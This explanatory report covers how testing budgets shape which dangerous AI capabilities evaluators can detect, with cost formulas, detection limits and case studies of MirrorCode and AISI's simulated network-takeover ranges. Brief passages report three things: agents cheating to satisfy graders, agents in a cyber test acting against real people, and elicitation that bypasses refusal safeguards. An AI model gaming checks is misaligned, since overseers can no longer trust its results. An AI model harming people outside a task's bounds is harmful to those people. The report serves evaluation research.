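# How the cost of testing shapes which dangerous AI capabilities regulators can detect

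## What a dangerous-capability test is and what its price is made of

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers (the companies that build AI models), governments, specialist firms and non-profits all run these tests. Many of the tests are now for agents, which are models that use software tools and work through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An agent test usually costs far more than the older kind, in which a model answered a question once and a grader marked the answer. One attempt by an agent can cost anywhere from a few cents to several thousand dollars. A tester with a fixed budget must therefore decide how many attempts to make, how long to let each one run and which dangers to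 leave out, and these decisions affect which capabilities the tester can detect.

### From a threat to a score

Test designers begin by working out how a model could lead to harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, calls this risk modelling. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tracing a path from a capability, such as a particular coding skill, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and then designing tests for the capabilities along that path.

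Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so to test whether it can break into a server and steal data, they set up an isolated computer with a known weakness and put a short secret text, the "flag", where only a successful intruder can read it. AISI uses this "capture the flag" format extensively, partly because a program can mark it by checking whether the agent returns the right text. Other dangers are harder to score automatically. For chemical and biological misuse, AISI also has experts probe the model by hand and uses studies that compare people working with a model to people working with ordinary tools such as internet search.

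A model by itself only takes in and produces text or similar data. To turn it into an agent, the tester adds a scaffold (some developers say "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the target computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of agents that attack and defend computer systems, ran such a loop in Inspect, AISI's free testing software. When the record of the work filled 90% of what the model could take in at once, the software compressed it so the agent could continue.

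The loop ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit. This is often a token limit, the maximum number of tokens an agent may use before the tester stops it. Tokens are the units of text, often fragments of words, in which providers measure and bill a model's use. *Beyond Success Rate* set its limit in dollars instead and did not tell the agents about it. An attempt is one complete try at one task, however it ends.

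The score depends on the setup as well as the model. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and AISI's methods include rewording the instructions, adding tools, training the model further on similar tasks and bypassing the safeguards that make it refuse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that elicitation is part of the measurement because a scaffold that tracks progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never finishes in a simpler scaffold.

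### Why testers repeat attempts

An agent may capture the flag on one attempt and fail on the next, even if the tester changes nothing. One reason is that models usually pick each token partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of tokens, and that these small differences then grow into different strategies. Results still varied with the randomness control set to zero, because the systems that run the models introduce small variations of their own. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third.

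Testers therefore try to estimate a pass rate: the probability that an attempt at a given task succeeds under stated conditions. The share of successes they observe is only an estimate of it. A related quantity is pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and the pass rate is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that passes a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, a measure called pass@10. For a dangerous capability, pass@10 may matter more than reliability, since an attacker can often retry after a failure, at least where the failed attempt does not alert the defender.

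The formula overstates the gain from repeated attempts when it is applied to an average over tasks with different pass rates. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five. If every task had a pass rate of 34.4%, the formula would give 88% within five. The real gain was smaller because more attempts add little on tasks the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

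In practice testers make m attempts at a task, count c successes, and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimated pass@5 is 78%. With none, the estimate is zero, even if the true pass rate is several per cent.

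### Who tests, and what depends on the result

Developers test their own models, and many have tied the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its Astra model, given the model's strong results in preliminary tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September after further testing, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its protections and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Anthropic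 made a similar judgement about chemical and biological risks when it chose protections for Claude Opus 5, treating the model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones.

Developers have an interest in the outcome of these tests, which is one reason to use third-party testers, meaning any organisation other than the developer. Some are public, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can draw on national-security expertise that private firms lack. Public testers from several countries also work together on methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise whose participants included Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission. Non-government testers include non-profits such as METR and specialist organisations such as Apollo Research and EquiStamp.

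Third-party testers mostly work with what developers choose to give them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who share a single connection to a model, soon hit its usage caps and sometimes have days where they once had weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside testers often tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Developers may also cover part of the cost, and METR lists several that have provided it with access and tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI are now expanding their work with outside testers, according to Huo's *This is how evaluators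 test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but developers may decline to take part, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

### The cost equation

The price of a test has a part that grows with every attempt and a part that the tester pays before the first attempt starts:

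total cost = (tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt × configurations) + fixed costs

A configuration is one combination of model version, scaffold and settings. A test with 20 tasks and 10 attempts per task for each of 2 configurations requires 400 attempts, which cost $4,000 at $10 each. If the tester also spent $60,000 preparing the tasks, the first test costs $64,000, and testing the next model the same way costs another $4,000.

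Now suppose the tester moves to longer, more realistic tasks at $200 per attempt. The same design would cost $80,000. A tester who still has only $4,000 can afford 20 attempts, one at each task in one configuration. For a task with a 10% pass rate, the chance of seeing any success in that configuration drops from 65% to 10%.

Costs multiply in the same way when software teams test their own agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of 50 tasks with 100 attempts each at $5 to $15 per attempt, which comes to $25,000 to $75,000 for every new release.

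The number of tasks is the easiest thing to cut. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, reduced a set of 1,507 tasks to 200 for routine testing, which saved 86.7% of the work. It selected the 200 to cover the features of the full set and preserve the pattern of earlier results. The smaller set is sensible for tracking progress, but a new model might have a rare skill that shows up only in the omitted tasks.

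The cost per attempt depends on how many tokens the agent uses and what each token costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) quotes $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, an attempt that reads two million tokens and writes half a million would cost $67.50 with the first and 40 cents with the second, though both are older models. Many scaffolds send the whole record of the work back to the model at every step, so doubling the number of steps can more than double the bill, although providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The choice of scaffold alone can also change the cost greatly. Hugging Face cites a comparison in which costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold across agent configurations.

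The cost per attempt varies even more across published tests. *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 agent attempts per model for an estimated $50 to $500, or 5 to 50 cents each, though the token counts and prices it lists imply about twice the estimate for the most expensive model. According to Hugging Face, one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper cost about $400, and a single attempt at one of the largest programming tasks in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* cost $2,600.

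Fixed costs are harder to estimate because much of the spending is staff time. AISI says that building its test suites took "thousands of hours". Hard tests may also require expensive materials. The head of EquiStamp told Axios that his firm would need to buy unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Measuring how long skilled people take on the same tasks makes scores more meaningful but adds to the cost. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in one suite and relied on estimates for the rest.

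Keeping the agent contained adds to the cost of a test. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes several teams' work on tighter internet controls and live monitoring before most testing could resume. A public tester also has to forgo some tests while it does such work.

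### Two kinds of error

A test can miss a capability that exists (a false negative) or indicate one that does not (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that better access and more time would reduce both. But a shortage of money mainly produces false negatives.

Success on a test is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a completed task shows that the system can do at least that much. A failed attempt may reflect bad luck, a token limit that stopped the agent halfway, a poorly designed scaffold, a refusal, or a real lack of ability. Ruling out the first four takes more attempts, longer attempts and more elicitation, all of which cost money. AISI acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token limit it uses to compare models over time understates what they can do.

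A capability that a test misses may still be within an attacker's reach. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time. A tester who spends $100 on ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who keeps trying would spend an average of $1,000 per success, which is cheap for a serious intrusion. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that testers who make repeated attempts report the expected cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) alongside the success rate.

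False positives usually have other causes. The agent may have seen the answer in its training data, or may have found a shortcut that satisfies the checker without doing the work. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. Such review takes staff time, so a tester with little money may also let some false positives through. But spending less on attempts does not in itself create false positives, and it readily hides real successes.

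Testers can try to save money by running cheaper tests first. The system that AISI described in its early lessons begins with automated tests lasting a few days. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of closer work and then, if necessary, to several weeks with outside experts or human trials. This reserves the most expensive methods for the cases that seem to need them most. But a false negative in the first round can prevent the later rounds, and AISI listed how often that might happen as an open question.

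## MirrorCode and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: when one attempt costs thousands of dollars

Testing in stages saves money only if the tester can still afford the long tests at the end. MirrorCode, a test of programming skill that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR and released in June 2026, gives an idea of what a long test costs. Programming skill is not dangerous in itself, but an agent carrying out a long cyberattack would probably also have to work for days, keep track of a large project and recover from mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many programming tests limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, and attempts last minutes or at most hours. A model that fails under such a limit might succeed if allowed to spend $250.

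### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In each MirrorCode task, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to programming language interpreters. The agent can run the original program any number of times and study the output. It also has the documentation and some example inputs, but no internet access.

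The new program must print exactly what the original prints. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them from the agent so that a program cannot pass by storing a table of known answers. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test. A simple scaffold provides a command line, a text editor and a tool that checks the work against the visible tests without ending the attempt. This tool makes MirrorCode easier in one respect than much real work, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network, where an intruder often cannot tell how far they have got. MirrorCode's developer, Tom Adamczewski, explained in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the tasks are specified so precisely that agents can measure their own progress.

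The most closely documented attempt is Claude Opus 4.7's work on gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The attempt took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which does not count as solving the task under the strict rule. An attempt at one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help.

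At the launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model solved any of the large tasks, but a month later Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quoted the MirrorCode paper as reporting that models had rebuilt large programs, including Apple's configuration language, pkl. The strict pass mark may explain part of the disagreement. In the figures Clark quotes, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and another four had an attempt above 99%.

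In a test of dangerous capabilities, one success is enough to show that a task is possible, so the share of programs with at least one perfect attempt would be the more useful figure. That share is 68%, while the best single model averages 56%.

### The price of a full pass, in money and in days

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs. An agent rebuilds each program in two programming languages, which makes 30 tasks, and gets three attempts at each task. An attempt may use up to 10 billion tokens and last up to seven days.

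One model therefore makes 90 attempts. The leaderboard lists no total cost, but the published prices can be used to estimate it. All 90 attempts would cost about $23,000 at $251 each, or $234,000 at $2,600 each. If a third of the attempts cost $2,600 and the rest $251, the total would be about $93,000.

The token limit allows far higher spending than that. At Claude Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million tokens read, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, and 90 such attempts would cost $13.5 million. Discounts for recently processed text would greatly reduce these costs, and the attempts with published prices cost far less. Still, a tester who adopted these limits could not know the final bill in advance.

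Time may be scarcer than money. An agent has to see the result of one command before it chooses the next, so extra computers let a tester run more attempts at once but cannot shorten a single attempt. If all 90 attempts used their full seven days, running them one after another would take 630 days, and running ten at a time would take 63. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could not have finished one seven-day attempt.

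The time limit can also cut off attempts that the tester could easily afford to continue. The 19-day attempt cost about $137 a day, so a seven-day limit would have ended it after roughly $960. For the MirrorCode paper, Epoch AI and METR set no time limit but allowed only 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the large programs. The leaderboard allows more tokens but less time, and Epoch AI warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

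Three attempts at a task also reveal little about rare successes. A useful measure here is the detection limit, which is the lowest pass rate at which a test would show at least one success with 95% probability. For n independent attempts at one task it is

detection limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three attempts, the limit is 63%. A model with a 10% pass rate on a task would fail all three attempts 73% of the time. To bring the limit down to 10%, the tester would need 29 attempts, which at $2,600 each would cost about $75,000 for a single task. Someone who only wanted the finished program, and did not mind failed attempts, would pay an average of $26,000 per success.

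### Thousands of cheaper attempts

Most agent tests cost much less per attempt than MirrorCode, and their total cost comes from making many attempts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. Together, they used about 2.5 billion tokens, a quarter of what MirrorCode's leaderboard allows for a single attempt.

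When attempts are short, running them on many computers at once saves a great deal of time. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Preparation was a bigger obstacle. Of the five fields they considered, only cybersecurity had an obvious link to dangerous capabilities. They postponed it before anyone had paid for an attempt because its benchmarks were difficult to connect to their system.

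The $40,000 mostly bought one attempt per task in each configuration. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, points out that the leaderboard also used at most two scaffolds per benchmark. Hugging Face calculates that repeating everything eight times, to learn how far the results depend on luck, would cost roughly $320,000. Even that would leave a high detection limit for any one task in any one configuration:

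| Attempts per task | Detection limit | Approximate cost of the whole leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | $40,000 |
| 3 | 63% | $120,000 |
| 8 | 31% | $320,000 |
| 29 | 10% | $1,160,000 |

These limits matter less for comparing agents, which is what Kapoor and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to do. An average over hundreds of tasks can compare agents reasonably well even if the result on each task is uncertain. But results on other tasks are little help to a tester who wants to know whether a model can ever complete one particular task.

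The choice of scaffold also complicates the budget. In a comparison Hugging Face describes, two agents did the same web-browsing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and solved 40%, while GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and solved 42%. The models also differed, so the scaffold doesn't explain the whole gap. But a $22,000 study by a project called Exgentic found a 33-fold spread in costs on identical tasks, which led Hugging Face to treat the scaffold as a main driver of cost in its own right.

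Paying more does not guarantee better elicitation either. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model think longer, lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Changing the scaffold sometimes helped much more. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than in the team's original scaffold. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved. Anyone relying on the original scaffold would have badly underestimated the model, and repeating the same attempts eight times would not have revealed the mistake.

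Some of the money goes on attempts that prove useless. After a costly round of testing, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one customer-service scaffold had leaked data that invalidated its results, and they excluded it. On two other benchmarks, according to Hugging Face, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of attempts. Testers can distinguish such errors from a real lack of ability by reading the records of failed attempts, which Kapoor's team did partly with language models. At $2 an attempt, a tester can usually repeat a spoiled one, but a fault on the eighteenth day of a MirrorCode attempt could waste thousands of dollars.

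The leaderboard had grown to 26,597 attempts by April 2026, but the Princeton team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. A newer project, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, also reports quality and cost, and it uses Exgentic's software.

### Saving money by testing fewer tasks

A tester who cannot pay for more attempts can drop some of the tasks. This works very well for question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face cites research that cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking the models in nearly the same order. Other researchers used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on such methods and explains that many questions measure overlapping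 abilities, so once a model has answered some of them, the others add little information.

Agent benchmarks offer much less to cut, because they often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks and each needs a complete attempt. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that works for one set of agents may not work for the next. Ndzomga studied eight agent benchmarks and proposed keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Hugging Face estimates that this reduces costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

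The rule comes from the theory of educational testing. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the information that the result gives about the agent's ability is proportional to

p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It is still 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, but only 0.0099, about 4% of the maximum, when p is 1%. A task that nearly every agent fails or nearly every agent solves rarely helps show which of two agents is better.

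In each of Ndzomga's comparisons, the best way of choosing tasks produced shorter tests that put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The shorter tests were much worse at predicting the scores themselves. They could account for about 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest comparisons, but only 65% for scaffolds that were missing from the earlier data. A regulator with a capability threshold needs to know how much a model can do, not just how it ranks against others.

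A more serious drawback for safety testing is that the rule removes the tasks that would reveal a new dangerous capability. Earlier agents have almost never shown such a capability, so the past success rate on those tasks is close to zero.

If a new model can reliably solve five tasks on a 100-task benchmark that no earlier agent could, a tester who keeps only 30 tasks of middling difficulty will miss all five, while one who picks 30 at random has an 84% chance of including at least one. Random selection would therefore be the better choice here, even though it gave less reliable rankings in Ndzomga's study. A tester mainly interested in new dangers could do better still by keeping the hardest tasks and dropping the easy ones. Epoch AI did something similar when it left MirrorCode's small programs off its leaderboard, though this also keeps the most expensive attempts.

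Some hard benchmarks have too few tasks of medium difficulty for the rule to work. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range, and Ndzomga left it out of the main results. A new test of a severe danger would often have the same problem, because its designers want current models to fail most of it.

Ndzomga proposes using the short version of a benchmark for routine ranking and the full version when capabilities change in a major way. That is sensible if models improve across the board, because a tester who sees a model suddenly solve nearly all the medium-difficulty tasks has a reason to pay for the hard ones. But a model with a narrow new skill, such as finding one kind of software flaw, might look ordinary on the medium-difficulty tasks, and the tester would have no reason to run the full set. Ling and colleagues describe a related weakness in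 methods that choose tasks based on past models' results. These methods can lose their advantage over random selection when a new model is much stronger than its predecessors.

### Cheaper capabilities and more expensive tests

The price of running a test changes quickly, and in two directions. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on several benchmarks by the lowest market prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest and strongest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

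The two trends are compatible. Better methods, cheaper hardware and competition lower the price of what models could already do, while the newest models are larger and reason for longer, so they use more computing to reach results that no earlier model could. Newer models do not always cost more to run, however. The Decoder reports that on MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

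In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) uses these trends to argue for expensive testing. A capability that only a well-funded tester can demonstrate today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. Testing the newest models thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year, but it would give society time to prepare. If the cost of the $2,600 MirrorCode attempt fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same work would cost $260 to $520 after one year and $26 to $104 after two.

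How much time such a test buys depends on who can spend more. Suppose a tester can pay up to T dollars for one success and an attacker can pay up to A, and the price of the capability falls by a factor of r each year. The tester can first see the capability when its price drops to T, and the attacker can first use it when the price drops to A. The warning, in years, is therefore

warning time = ln(T / A) / ln(r)

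If the tester can pay $10,000 and the attacker $1,000, the tester gets 12 months' warning when prices fall tenfold a year and 17 months when they fall fivefold. Cottier gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and at 900-fold the warning would last only four months. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures, partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use. But like Cottier, they found that prices fell faster for stronger models, with falls of 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a set of difficult science questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

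If the attacker can pay more than the tester, the formula gives a negative number and there is no warning. The argument is therefore strongest for criminals and amateurs with little money, and weak for states, which may be able to outspend any public tester. The argument also assumes that testers run the test as soon as they can afford it. A tester who has access to a model for only a few days before release, and makes three attempts at each task, may see the capability much later than the formula implies.

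It is also unclear how well the measured rates apply to long agent tasks. Gundlach and colleagues mostly used data from science questions and mathematics problems. For software repair, the closest thing in the study to agent work, they had only 21 data points from 19 models, so the estimate was uncertain. The average fall in cost was similar to that for the other tasks, but nobody has measured the trend for attempts that last days. Even so, the downward trend seems clear enough to justify some expensive testing. If costs fell only threefold a year, a tester who can spend ten times as much as an attacker would have about two years' warning.

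As the newest models become more expensive, a tester with a fixed budget can run fewer attempts and may miss more capabilities. On the podcast about benchmarks, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham suggested comparing the world's spending on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, and Adamczewski argued that higher costs are acceptable as long as people value the answers. But public testers do not receive a share of that revenue. Suppose a public tester's budget pays for 100 attempts at a task with this year's best model, which gives a detection limit of 3%. If the price of an attempt triples next year, the same budget pays for 33 attempts and the limit rises to 9%. If the price rises 18-fold, the budget pays for only five attempts, and the tester could miss a capability that appears in four attempts out of ten.

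## The Last Ones: what ten attempts can and cannot show

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, was the first to complete a simulated takeover of a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten and had also taken over a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so luck could account for much of the difference between them.

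### The two networks and the results

The first network, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out a multi-step attack. It has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps. It must scout the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original setup, in which the agent had a simple scaffold, standard hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

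According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts, including the three in which it finished. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six times, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in three of ten attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview also solved the second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery.

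Both ranges are easier than a well-protected company network because nobody defends them and an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. Harder ranges have followed, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest of them.

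The attempts were cheap compared with MirrorCode's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts would cost about $850. The token bill is therefore probably not the main reason for stopping at ten. Each attempt also uses some of the time the tester has with the model, and staff have to check the records afterwards.

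### How much the pass rate could differ from the score

Three successes in ten is an observed share of 30%, but the pass rate behind it could be much lower or higher. If a model has pass rate p, the probability of exactly s successes in n independent attempts is

P(s) = C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

This formula gives the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%, because a model with a 7% pass rate would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and a model with a 65% pass rate would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them.

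| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The April result is therefore consistent with a success rate as low as one in 15 or as high as two in three. If each attempt cost $85, an attacker would pay about $1,270 per success at the lower rate and $130 at the higher one. Either price would be cheap for an intrusion that takes an expert 20 hours, so for many decisions the uncertainty about the success rate matters less than the fact that the model succeeded at all.

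The interval matters more when someone wants to know whether the newer version was better. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that both versions had the same pass rate. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If chance alone had divided those nine successes between the versions, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%, so this one is not significant. The newer version would have needed to succeed in nine of its ten attempts for the difference to be significant.

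This does not mean that the two versions were equally good. If their true pass rates were 30% and 60%, a tester who made ten attempts with each would usually find no significant difference. To have an 80% chance of finding one, the tester would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each version, which would cost $6,800 to $8,500 in total at $85 per attempt.

A Bayesian analysis of the same evidence may be more useful to a regulator. It starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each pass rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every pass rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 90% probability that the newer version had the higher pass rate on The Last Ones. Given this result and its success on Cooling Tower, the newer version was probably better, but the data provide little information about how much better.

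### When every attempt fails

For a model with pass rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The detection limit is the pass rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for ten attempts it is 26%. To find how many attempts a tester needs to exclude a given pass rate, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. It follows that after n failures and no successes, the highest plausible pass rate is about 3/n. For 100 failures this gives 3%, close to the exact figure of 2.95%. For ten it gives 30%, which is a little too high.

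The table shows how many attempts must all fail before a tester can rule out each pass rate with 95% confidence. The prices are for a cheap agent attempt, a fairly long one and the $2,600 MirrorCode attempt.

| Pass rate to exclude | Attempts needed | At $10 each | At $100 each | At $2,600 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 | $2,900 | $75,400 |
| 5% | 59 | $590 | $5,900 | $153,400 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 | $29,900 | $777,400 |

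Ruling out a 1% pass rate on The Last Ones would take 299 attempts, which would cost about $25,400 at $85 each. A government could easily afford that for one network and one model. The cost is harder to justify across many models and many kinds of attack, and that many attempts might not fit into a few days of access.

Mythos Preview was the first model that AISI saw finish, but an older model might have finished occasionally with more full-length attempts. In the April comparison, three older models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex) each had 15 attempts at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to the full 100 million. Five attempts have a detection limit of 45%. A model with a 10% pass rate would fail all five 59% of the time, and one with a 30% pass rate 17% of the time. The 15 shorter attempts have a detection limit of 18%, but it applies to the pass rate at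 10 million tokens, which may be much lower than the rate at 100 million.

Similarly, a model that succeeds in all five attempts at a task could still have a pass rate as low as 55%. This rarely matters when testing for a dangerous capability, but it would matter to anyone using the same test to show that a safeguard always works.

Measuring a pass rate precisely takes more attempts than detecting a success. For a margin of error m, the usual approximation is

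n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a pass rate takes the most attempts when the rate is 50%: 97 for a margin of ±10 percentage points and 385 for ±5 points. At a pass rate of 30%, the numbers are 81 and 323. So a tester trying to tell whether a pass rate is 25% or 35% needs more attempts than one trying to exclude a pass rate of 1%. At $2,600 each, 385 attempts would cost about $1 million.

All these figures assume that the attempts are independent and share the same pass rate, and that the tester fixed their number in advance. A tester who stops at the first success needs different formulas. A faulty scaffold could cause all 299 attempts to fail, and running more would not fix that.

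### Another attempt or another task

A hundred more attempts at The Last Ones would measure the pass rate on that test more precisely, but they would not show whether the model can break into a different network. In April, Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones three times but could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI found that it got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections rather than on the industrial equipment, so the result showed little about the model's skill with operational technology.

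Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to separate the two sources of uncertainty. Miller treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. If a tester makes K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the average score is

variance = (B + W / K) / n

B is the variance between tasks, or how much the pass rate differs from one task to another. W is the average variance within a task, which arises because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Repeating attempts reduces only the term containing W, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

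If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as in Miller's example, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The next table applies the formula to 20 attempts. The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far the average score typically falls from the average over all possible tasks.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 task, 20 attempts | 30 points |
| 2 tasks, 10 attempts each | 22 points |
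| 5 tasks, 4 attempts each | 16 points |
| 20 tasks, 1 attempt each | 11 points |

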